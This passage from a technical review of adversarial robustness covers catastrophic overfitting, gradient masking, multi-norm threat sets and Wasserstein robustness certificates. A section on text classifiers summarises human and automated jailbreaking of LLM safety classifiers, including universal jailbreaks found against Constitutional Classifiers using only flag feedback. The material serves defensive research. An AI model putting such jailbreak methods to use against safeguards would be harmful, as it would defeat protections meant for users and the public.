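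The best models have also improved more than the averages show. The MeanSparse network's clean accuracy is 5.9 points behind that of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, but only 1.7 behind that of WideResNet-40-8, a related network that Bunzel uses to represent the largest networks of this type. Mądry and colleagues lost about eight points on a comparable design in 2017. Some of the improvement comes from hundreds of millions of synthetic images, which the ordinary WideResNet-40-8 never had, so the gap at equal data is probably more than 1.7 points. On harder tasks the gap remains large whichever comparison is used. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, about 21 points behind the best ordinary classifier, and 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack.

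## How classifiers trained on attacks fail against other attacks

A network trained on attacked images learns to withstand one way of making adversarial inputs within one threat set. An attacker can use a different method or a different threat set. Networks trained with PGD usually lose only a few points of accuracy against a stronger attack within the same threat set, but other defences with similar test results have dropped to zero accuracy.

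### Catastrophic overfitting

Most of the time in PGD training goes to computing the attack, so the obvious way to speed it up is to go back to a single step. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, timed both methods on CIFAR-10 with a small network, PreActResNet-18. One pass through the training images took 11.0 seconds with a one-step attack and 59.1 seconds with ten-step PGD.

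In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter made one-step training work by starting FGSM from a random point in the threat set. They also found that this training can fail suddenly. Accuracy under multi-step attacks drops from its peak to almost zero within a few weight updates, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that the network overfits to the weak attack, not to the training images. The paper also reports the collapse with a second one-step attack, so the problem is not specific to FGSM.

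The table shows how the collapse depends on the radius. Lin and colleagues tested each CIFAR-10 network at the end of training, using 50-step PGD with ten random restarts.

| Training method | Seconds per epoch | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 11.0 | 46.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with stronger noise (N-FGSM) | 11.0 | 47.91% | 36.23% | 27.14% | 8.30% |
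| GradAlign | 36.1 | 47.77% | 34.87% | 27.90% | 11.53% |
| N-FGSM with the penalty of Lin and colleagues | 11.2 | 48.31% | 36.52% | 28.20% | 12.97% |
| PGD, 10 steps (20 at 32/255) | 59.1 | 50.67% | 38.60% | 29.34% | 16.10% |

A defender who tested only at 8/255 would see little difference between the first two rows. A larger network can also collapse at a smaller perturbation size. In the doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) trained WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 0.00% after random-start FGSM training, 49.72% after N-FGSM and 53.70% after ten-step PGD. Lin does not name the test attack beside these figures, but the chapter's stated test is again PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. The two nonzero figures are therefore probably a few points higher than AutoAttack would give.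 On the smaller network, where Lin ran both attacks, N-FGSM scored 47.91% under PGD and 44.43% under AutoAttack.

The collapse is possible because FGSM uses only the end point of its step. Suppose the loss on an image is 0.4 at the start, 2.5 halfway along the step and 0.3 at the end. FGSM training uses the end point, where the loss is even lower than at the start, so there is almost nothing to correct. PGD can stop halfway, where the network gives the wrong answer.

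Lin and colleagues call an attacked image "abnormal" if the attack lowered its loss instead of raising it. In a training run with perturbations of up to 16/255, the number of abnormal images rose from 0 to 70 within 18 updates, while accuracy under PGD fell to nearly zero. They report that training on abnormal images distorts the loss surface further, which produces more of them. Leaving these images out of training delayed the collapse in accuracy but did not prevent it, so they speed up the collapse, but something else must start it.

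Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a small network with plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 updates. Between two neighbouring saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Agreement between the FGSM and PGD directions also fell from 0.82 to 0.00, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In a finer-grained measurement, agreement began to fall 200 to 300 updates before robustness did, so a check once per epoch would miss the early drop.

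Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a robust version of the network to a collapsed one. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the path, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69 to 77%. So minimizing the loss does not push the weights away from the collapsed version or keep them from reaching it.

Several other explanations concern what the collapsed network relies on:

- *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) traces the damage to the early layers, which change first. Lin's thesis adds that a few large weights there let the network recognise one-step attacks, and that removing them restores part of the lost robustness.
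- Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that an attacker plants during training to control a network's output. Here the perturbation itself acts as a weak trigger.
- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely forgets features shared by several classes.
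- *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) points to the images with the largest gradients. Training on those alone at 12/255 led to collapse, and training on the images with the smallest gradients did not.

Most of this evidence is correlational, and the forgotten features in particular could be a result of the collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) come closer to showing a cause in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*. They induced the collapse by modifying the training images with features that help to tell the classes apart but are not enough for robustness.

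#### Remedies

Adding more noise is the remedy that takes the least extra compute. N-FGSM draws its random start from a range twice as wide as the threat set, and it collapsed in the table only at 32/255, where its three runs varied widely. GradAlign penalises a network when its gradients point in different directions at neighbouring inputs, because this bending makes FGSM inaccurate. It avoided collapse at all four radii but took more than three times as long as plain one-step training. Lin and colleagues penalise the number of abnormal images and how sharply the network's outputs change on them. Their penalty adds only 0.2 seconds per epoch, but its settings need tuning for each radius and dataset.

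Pan's guard tests the network on held-out images after every epoch and replaces the weights with their running average if accuracy under PGD has dropped too far below its best. Many training procedures already keep this average, and the network with averaged weights stayed at 44 to 46% accuracy under PGD while the network itself collapsed. On CIFAR-10, the underlying method, which uses a one-step attack and two extra loss terms, collapsed in half of its runs without the guard and in none with it. With the guard, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The guard does not work for plain FGSM training, because there the average eventually drifts too. Pan measured the drift on plain FGSM, so there is less direct evidence that drift also explains the collapses the guard repairs.

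Stopping training early also works, but it can make a fragile method look stable. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty training methods on the same networks and data, and scored the version of each network that did best on held-out images during training. Scored this way, plain FGSM training gets 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Lin's thesis scores the network at the end of training instead, and plain FGSM gets 0.00% under PGD at the same radius. The best fast methods now come close to the accuracy of PGD training. NuAT, which penalises differences between outputs on clean and attacked images, reached 50.10% under AutoAttack after 2,937 seconds of training, compared with 50.49% after 7,027 seconds for PGD with weight averaging.

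In the benchmark, ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 47.19% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 32.46% under AutoAttack over three runs, with standard deviations of 8.82 and 25.27. If two of the runs scored alike, the third collapsed to about 37% under PGD and 3% under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao chose each run's final version by its accuracy under ten-step PGD, which can favor a network that withstands short PGD attacks but fails against stronger ones.

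### Gradient masking

ELLE's third run is probably a case of gradient masking, where adversarial inputs still exist but the gradients no longer lead an attacker to them. Pan saw the same thing after the collapse, when the network had 86% accuracy against three-step PGD but ten-step PGD destroyed that accuracy.

A defence can mask gradients without any training. Suppose it rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixels. But raising a pixel by 2, from 103 to 105, raises its rounded value by 16, from 96 to 112. A gradient attack misses such changes, so the network appears safe.

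In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. When a defence used a step such as rounding, the attack kept that step when running the network forwards but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. When a defence added randomness, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. PGD training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients.

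They also listed warning signs: one-step attacks beating multi-step ones, attacks without gradients beating attacks with them, and accuracy that does not reach zero as the radius grows without limit. The plateau that Fok and colleagues reported for their fraud detector is an example of the last sign.

Many researchers then began testing against adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for the particular defence, but these tests also missed successful attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, although the researchers who proposed them had tried to use adaptive attacks. The thirteen were chosen for teaching purposes, so the result is little evidence of what share of all defences would fail. But it shows that it is difficult to design the strongest attack on one's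 own defence. A researcher who hopes the defence will hold also has little incentive to keep trying.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack and found lower accuracy than originally claimed in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

Evaluators in 2025 and 2026 mostly treat AutoAttack as the minimum. Talluri's review gives three reasons why it may not be sufficient:

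1. Li and colleagues (2025) found that TRADES can mask gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β, so even an established training method needs checking each time. They test whether an attack has actually converged, which it has when no small step inside the threat set would raise the loss further.
2. Kassis and colleagues (2025) examined diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and has an image generator remove it before classification. Earlier evaluations had computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly and sampled too few random draws. With both corrected, the reported robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies.
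3. Guo and colleagues found that one part of an attack's loss can swamp the rest and steer the search badly. Their attack, which separates the parts, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

These second-hand accounts all come from one author, Talluri, who also offers an automated toolkit for such tests. Talluri reports that the toolkit's screening step was right in 92% of the cases it flagged as masking. That figure excludes the dangerous cases, where the step failed to flag a masked defence.

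### Threat sets outside the training

A classifier that withstands every attack in one threat set can still fail against attacks in another. The l1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, is a third common threat set besides the l-infinity and l2 balls. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, typical radii are 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. At these radii, none of the three balls contains another. An l-infinity attack that shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an l2 length of 1.74 and an l1 total of 96, far outside the other two balls. An l2 attack can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the l-infinity limit. An l1 attack can change twelve values from 0 to 1.

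Robustness to one attack can even be incompatible with robustness to another. For example, a dataset might have two classes and 101 features. In class A the first feature is 1 and the other hundred are 0.1 each, and in class B every sign is reversed. A classifier that uses only the first feature withstands any l-infinity attack of radius 0.2, which can lower that feature only to 0.8. An l1 attack with a total of 2 defeats it by moving the feature from 1 to −1. A classifier that adds up the other hundred features has the opposite weakness. Their sum in class A is 10, and the l1 attack can lower it only to 8, but the l-infinity attack can reverse all hundred signs at once.

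No classifier can withstand both attacks. The l-infinity attack turns the class A input into one with 1 in the first coordinate and −0.1 everywhere else. The l1 attack turns the class B input into the same input, and a classifier can give it only one label. Tramèr and Boneh proved a trade-off of this kind for a simple statistical model in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). Photographs need not have this problem, because their classes may differ in ways that survive both attacks.

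In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, a CIFAR-10 network trained only on l-infinity attacks classified about half of the test images correctly under those attacks, but fewer than one in five under l1 attacks of radius 12. A defender can train on l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks together by running all three on each image and using either the worst result or the average. The paper's own method runs a single attack that tries a step of each kind at every iteration and keeps whichever raises the loss most. A network trained this way classified 47.0% of test images correctly under all three attacks, at radii of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 respectively. That is only a few points below what the network trained only on l-infinity attacks achieved against l-infinity attacks alone.

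Defended classifiers can still fail against attacks outside the norms the defender chose. According to Talluri's summary, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Counting only the worst result for each model, accuracy was below random guessing. Average accuracy over the attacks had improved in newer models, which hid the problem. The worst case over the 180 combinations of attack type and strength depends heavily on how strong the strongest attack is, so the result is better evidence that averages mislead than that these models are useless.

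In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the ℓ1 limit and added a cap on how much any single value could change. In 18 tests on ordinarily trained networks, three established attacks kept a median of 97% of their success under caps of 32/255 or less. So most ℓ1 attacks do not need the large, isolated changes people associate with them, and a defence that removes conspicuous pixels would stop few of them.

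In one test the success rate rose under the cap, from 63.50% to 67.25%. Since the cap only removes options, the uncapped attack must have failed on some images it could have broken. Enforcing the cap during the search gave success rates up to 88 percentage points higher than trimming the finished attack. Adversarially trained networks varied much more in their response to the cap, so any single setting is a poor test of them.

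### Text classifiers

A distance ball around a text is not a useful threat set, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while replacing nearly every word can preserve it. A defender wants the threat set to include every text that a person would still put in the same class as the original, and only people can judge which texts those are.

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, tried adversarial training under these conditions and described the project in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022). A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a classifier was meant to reject almost every continuation in which someone got hurt. Injury stood in for a catastrophe that a future system must never cause, so missing one injurious continuation was considered much worse than needlessly rejecting many harmless ones.

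The attackers, mostly human contractors, wrote passages that described an injury but got past the classifier. Some used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's output and suggested replacements. The team added the successful passages and automatic paraphrases to the training data, then repeated the process.

Even before adversarial training, a very strict threshold let the baseline classifier cut the share of injurious continuations on ordinary story prompts from about 2.4% to 0.003%, with little loss in the quality of the remaining text. Adversarial training then roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It did not hurt performance on ordinary prompts.

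Doubling the time an attack takes is a small gain, since anyone with an hour could still expect to succeed. The tested attackers also used the same methods as those who had supplied the training data, so the figures are little evidence of how the classifier would do against new methods. In a later retrospective, Redwood's researchers wrote that they had fallen well short of their aim. They still found failures among randomly sampled continuations, adversarial training had not lowered their rate, and some of the remaining misses were glaring.

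Later systems use the same basic idea at a much larger scale to guard language models against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce material its developer meant it to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic started from a list of permitted and forbidden content. They used language models to turn the list into synthetic training examples, then varied the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and rewriting them in known styles of attack. One classifier screens the user's input, and another screens the output as the model generates it.

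On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. Paid testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly every forbidden question. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a later version for a week in an eight-level challenge, four participants passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

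*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) addressed one weakness of that design, which classified the output without the surrounding conversation. The new classifier evaluates the whole exchange. A first stage that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a second stage that uses more. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, and that more than 1,700 hours of testing had produced no attack that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unguarded model's.

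Like accuracy under PGD, hours of human testing show only that particular attackers failed with particular methods. Other filters have done badly against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues combined automated search with human effort to attack twelve recent defences for language models, four of them filters. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

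*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated method that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The method needed no gradients or scores, only whether the system had flagged each attempt. Because the search triggers many flags before it succeeds, the institute's researchers recommend that defenders also look for suspicious patterns across many requests, which a classifier that judges each exchange separately cannot detect.

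## Charging the attacker for distance: robustness to shifted data distributions

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proposed a form of adversarial training that, unlike PGD training, carries a guarantee under certain conditions. The attacker may move an input any distance but is penalized for the distance. The guarantee limits the average loss on a shifted version of the data and does not cover any single input.

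### The distance between two distributions

A distribution here describes which inputs a classifier will face and how often each occurs. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average transport cost of turning one into the other by moving inputs. Suppose the first distribution is split evenly between the values 0 and 1, the second is split evenly between 1 and 2, and the transport cost of a move is the square of its length. Moving every input up by 1 gives an average cost of 1. Leaving the 1s in place and moving the 0s to 2 gives an average cost of 2, because half the inputs have a cost of 4 and the rest have none. The Wasserstein distance is the smaller average, 1.

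In general,

$$W_c(P,Q) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\pi}\big[c(a,b)\big]$$

where π ranges over all plans for turning P into Q, each pair (a, b) is one move in the plan, and c(a, b) is what that move costs. Sinha and colleagues use the squared Euclidean distance as the cost, and an infinite cost for changing the label. Their attacker can redraw an 8 but can't change the fact that "8" is the right answer. A defender can put the same infinite price on any feature out of the attacker's reach, such as the pixels outside a small patch.

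A limit on the Wasserstein distance lets the attacker alter inputs as well as change how often they occur. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would not work here because it is infinite whenever the new distribution contains an input that the old one lacked, so a limit on it only lets the attacker change how often the existing inputs occur.

### A price instead of a limit

With a hard limit ρ on the distance, robust training minimises the worst average loss over every distribution P within ρ of the data distribution P₀. Sinha and colleagues call this problem intractable for deep networks at arbitrary ρ. They replace the limit with a price γ, so the attacker maximises the loss minus γ times the transport cost:

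$$\sup_P \big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] - \gamma W_c(P,P_0)\big\} = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)], \qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0) = \sup_z \big\{\ell(\theta;z) - \gamma\, c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

Here ℓ is the loss, and φ is the penalised loss at one input z₀. Because distance is penalised rather than limited, the best destination for each input doesn't depend on the others, and the search over distributions splits into a separate search for each training input. Under a shared limit, moving one input farther would leave less distance for the others, so the attacker would have to plan all the moves together.

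The defender chooses the penalty γ, not ρ. A high γ keeps the attacker close to the original inputs, and a low γ lets it move farther away. The defender can compute the average transport cost of the attacker's changes only after training. Sinha and colleagues call this average the achieved level of robustness.

### Why a high price makes the search solvable

Finding the worst input is hard when the loss has many local maxima, because gradient ascent may reach one that isn't the highest. Subtracting a penalty for distance from the original input adds downward curvature. Suppose there is one feature and the second derivative of the loss never exceeds 3. If the penalty is γ times the squared distance and γ = 2, it contributes −4, so the second derivative of the penalized loss never exceeds −1. The penalized loss then has a single maximum, which gradient ascent finds. With γ = 1, the penalized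 loss can still curve upwards and may have several maxima.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the inner problem is strongly concave when γ exceeds L, the fastest rate at which the gradient of the loss can change as the input moves. This holds for any cost that curves at least as much as half the squared distance. The full squared distance curves twice as much, so γ only needs to exceed L/2.

ReLU networks have no finite L, because their slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Sinha and colleagues instead use ELUs, which follow a smooth exponential curve for negative inputs and otherwise match ReLUs.

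Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Take a training input and run 15 gradient steps on the loss minus γ times the cost, starting from the input itself.
2. Update the weights with the gradient of the loss at the point reached.

Unlike PGD, this attack needs no projection, because the distance penalty already pulls the attacked input back toward the original. Strong concavity also closes the gap in the theory of PGD training by making the worst input unique. Danskin's theorem then applies, so the gradient at that input is the true gradient of the penalised loss.

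Sinha and colleagues prove that the weights approach a point where this gradient vanishes, at the same rate as in ordinary training of a smooth network. These weights may not be the best ones. Stopping the inner search early adds an error that further training does not remove. Their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as other adversarial training methods of the time.

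### Deriving the certificate

Take any distribution P within distance ρ of P₀. The average loss on P equals the attacker's profit, E[ℓ] − γW, plus the bill, γW. The profit is at most the average penalised loss, because that is the highest profit any attacker can make. The bill is at most γρ. So for every γ ≥ 0,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]$$

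The defender can choose the γ that makes the right side smallest. When the loss and distance functions are continuous, this smallest value equals the true worst case, so replacing the limit on distance with a penalty does not loosen the bound if γ is chosen correctly.

The defender doesn't know P₀ and has only n examples from it. Sinha and colleagues therefore replace the average over P₀ with the average over the examples and add a sampling term. The bound then holds for all weights, distance penalties and budgets at once, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t). The sampling term grows with t.

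This term is the weak part of the certificate. In the version for losses that change smoothly with the weights, it grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of training examples. For a million weights and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, √(d/n) is about 4.1, before multiplying by other factors that include unspecified constants, while guessing uniformly among the ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave the term out of their plots.

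A defender can avoid the sampling term by certifying a fixed set of test inputs instead of the whole population. The derivation works for any starting distribution, including one made up of only those test inputs. An attacker who moves every input by at most √ρ never exceeds the budget, so the same bound also holds for the average worst-case loss over l2 balls of radius √ρ. The guarantee covers only altered versions of those test inputs.

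### The certificate for the two-feature classifier

The linear classifier from the opening section has margin 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, which is 1 at the input (1, 0.5). Suppose the loss is the negative of this margin and the cost is the squared Euclidean distance. A budget of ρ = 0.04 then allows a typical move of √0.04 = 0.2.

If the attacker moves the input by a distance r in the worst direction, the loss rises by √5·r and the attacker pays γr². The profit is highest at r = √5/(2γ), where it is 5/(4γ). The certificate therefore allows the loss to rise by at most

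$$0.04\,\gamma + \frac{5}{4\gamma}$$

This bound is 0.705 at γ = 2 and 0.525 at γ = 10, both valid but loose. It is smallest at γ ≈ 5.59, where the two terms are equal and sum to √5 × 0.2, or about 0.447. The average score, which starts at 1, therefore cannot fall below about 0.553. The attacker reaches that value by moving the input to about (0.821, 0.589), so the certificate is exact.

A general rule gives the same number. If the loss can rise by at most L per unit of distance, where L now limits the slope rather than the curvature, the average loss rises by at most L times the allowed distance. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) cites earlier proofs that this bound is tight for linear models. For deep networks it tends to be loose, because L has to be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the input space.

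### What the experiments showed

Sinha and colleagues first trained tiny networks on two-dimensional points, with one class inside a circle and the other outside. About 70% of the points lay inside, so the safest boundary is further out than the midpoint of the gap between the classes. Penalty training pushed the boundary outwards more than ordinary training or FGSM-style training did. The boundary was evenly round with ELUs but lopsided with ReLUs. The certificate, without its sampling term, almost equalled the measured worst-case loss near the achieved level of robustness.

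On MNIST, every training method in the comparison kept at least 99% clean accuracy. Penalty training made fewer errors under PGD attacks than single-step or PGD training, in both the l2 and l-infinity norms. The radius for the other methods was set to match the robustness that penalty training achieved, which makes the comparison fair. However, the experiment covered only one small network on an easy dataset, with 15-step attacks.

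Even here, the inner problem was strongly concave, as the guarantee requires, for only 98% of the training images. On the rest, gradient ascent may stop below the true maximum, which would make the computed certificate too low. Checking the curvature at each training image is also only approximate, because the condition must hold at every point the attacker might reach. The bound holds for every γ, so a defender could certify with a higher γ than the one used in training and accept a looser bound.

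When Sinha and colleagues halved γ to train against a stronger attacker, concavity failed for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between the methods mostly disappeared. Against large attacks, their penalty training did worse than methods trained on l-infinity attacks, and they describe it as just another heuristic in this range.

They also trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart in a simulation. During training, the attacker could push the cart and pole into worse positions, subject to a penalty. They then changed the physics without retraining. The table gives the number of steps before the pole fell or the cart strayed too far, averaged over 1,000 trials of at most 400 steps each.

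| Simulation | Ordinary training | Penalty training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

This is the clearest gain in the paper, though the only comparison was with ordinary training. It involves a shift in conditions that no attacker chose. A distance between distributions describes such a shift more naturally than a ball around each input does.

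### An average can hide many errors

The two-feature classifier can have an average score of at least 0.553 and still get many answers wrong. Suppose 100 inputs all have a score of 1. If the attacker can move each input by an l2 distance of at most 0.2, all of them stay correctly classified. If the attacker is limited only to an average squared distance of 0.04, it has a total of 4 to divide among the inputs as it likes. Moving one input to the decision boundary takes a distance of 1/√5, or a squared distance of 0.2, so the attacker can bring 20 inputs to the boundary and leave the other 80 unchanged. The average score is then 0.8, well above the certified 0.553, but a fifth of the inputs are misclassified or on the verge of it.

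An attacker limited by the average distance it moves images is stronger than one confined to a norm ball of the same size. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that it can move images near the decision boundary less and those further away more. The norm ball is the special case in which the limit applies to the largest move. They note that earlier papers used the average limit to motivate their training but tested their networks with norm-ball attacks. Their own attack moves each image in proportion to the steepness of its loss, and ignores images that the network already gets wrong.

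Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, found a stronger attack that also chooses how much of each input's probability to move. With a single input of score 1 and a budget of 0.04, moving all of its probability leaves it far from the boundary, but moving a fifth of it reaches the boundary. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a limit on the average squared distance, their attack lowered every network's accuracy more than any rival attack did, so accuracy figures from the earlier attacks were too high.

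Some of these extra errors may not be real errors, because a longer move is more likely to change what an image shows. The attacker in the example moves the 20 inputs it attacks by 0.447, more than twice the radius of the ball. Sinha and colleagues show an altered 8 that their network read as a 3, and they remark that such mistakes by their network looked reasonable to the eye.

#### Low loss and high accuracy

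Le and colleagues also proved that a classifier with lower worst-case loss can have lower robust accuracy. For example, on 100 inputs with shifts too small to change any score, classifier A has a margin of 0.001 on every input, so it is always right, and its average logistic loss is 0.6926. Classifier B has a margin of 10 on one input and −0.001 on the other 99. Its average loss is 0.6867, so minimizing the loss would select B, even though it is right on only one input.

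They show that such reversals are possible at every radius for cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and for other losses that depend on the margin. Only a loss that takes one fixed value for right answers and a higher one for wrong answers, apart from an offset for each label, always ranks classifiers correctly. Such a loss is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives no direction for training. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy and accuracy ranked in opposite orders, although they had only estimates of the worst case for these networks.

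The certificate of Sinha and colleagues is still valid, but the proof shows that comparing certificates is not a sound way to choose between two networks. A very small certificate does limit the error rate. When a network misclassifies an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss on that input is at least 0.693. If the certified average loss is 0.069, the network can misclassify at most 10% of inputs under any shift within the budget.

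### Beyond smooth networks and small shifts

Chu bounded the rise in the average loss without requiring the loss to be smooth or even continuous. For each squared distance, the method plots the most that the loss can rise when any one input in the dataset moves that far. It then draws the lowest concave curve that stays on or above the plot. The curve's height at ρ is the bound.

In the two-feature example, minus the score rises by √5 times the distance. This is a concave function of squared distance, and its value at 0.04 is 0.447, as before. The error, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, stays at 0 until the squared distance reaches 0.2, then jumps to 1. The lowest concave curve above it climbs in a straight line to 1 at 0.2, so its value at 0.04 is 0.2, which matches the fifth of the inputs that the attacker could spoil.

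The exact plot is usually intractable for a deep network, so Chu substitutes a looser curve, computed layer by layer. Chu reports that, on a regression task with real data, this curve was tighter than bounds based on the steepest slope. The layer-by-layer rules cover recent designs, including attention layers, which the 2017 analysis didn't address.

Bai, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that a fixed penalty γ may be the best one for some budget, but nothing guarantees that it is close to the best for the budget a defender has in mind. They instead keep the budget and approximate the worst-case loss as the ordinary loss plus the budget times the root-mean-square size of the gradient. The formula requires a limit on the slope of the loss but not on its curvature. It also works for l-infinity distances, which the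 concavity argument doesn't cover because the squared largest change does not curve in every direction. The approximation is accurate only for very small budgets and, as Chu notes, is not an upper bound, so it yields a training method without a certificate.

Bai and colleagues used this method to fine-tune five already robust networks from RobustBench on CIFAR-10 for up to 20 epochs, with a version of the TRADES loss in which the attacker has an average budget. The networks became more robust to attacks of this kind and kept their robustness to norm-ball attacks. The gains were smaller for networks that had trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images. The team measured robustness with its own 20-step attack, and Le and colleagues have since found a stronger one, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

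Researchers still use the penalty form despite these objections. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes it as a common practical variant of the hard limit and tests two new training methods on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physics. The more robust method uses a network that is convex in its inputs. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) extends the penalty to cases where deploying a model shifts the data, as when borrowers change their behaviour in response to a credit score.

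*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) converts a proven limit on how fast the network's output can change into a bound on the average loss under a shift of a given size. The limit may come from the weights or from a sound verifier, and it needn't be tight. The method doesn't require a concave inner problem. It does assume that the shift changes which inputs occur but not the correct label for each input, which nobody can check from unlabelled data.

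## Measuring distance by human perception instead of pixel change

PGD training and the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues both use pixel change as a proxy for the change a person would see. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still calls the relationship between pixel norms and human perception "not straightforward". A picture can look the same after a large pixel change or show something else after a small one.

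### Small pixel changes that alter the class

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their label, so the usual test may wrongly count some answers as errors. It also wrongly counts a success when the classifier keeps the old label on an image that now shows something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a network that has learned to ignore changes of that size still outputs 3.

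For any image, let ε* be the distance to the nearest image that people would put in another class. A classifier that is robust at a radius larger than ε* must wrongly give that nearby image the original image's label. A smaller radius avoids this mistake but allows errors on images farther away that still show the original object. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the pixels by an l2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible, so any l2 radius that covers the noise also covers the pineapple.

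A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would remove the conflict. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could correctly classify a new image by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the closest. A practical distance can reduce the conflict, but it will make mistakes for the same reasons that classifiers do.

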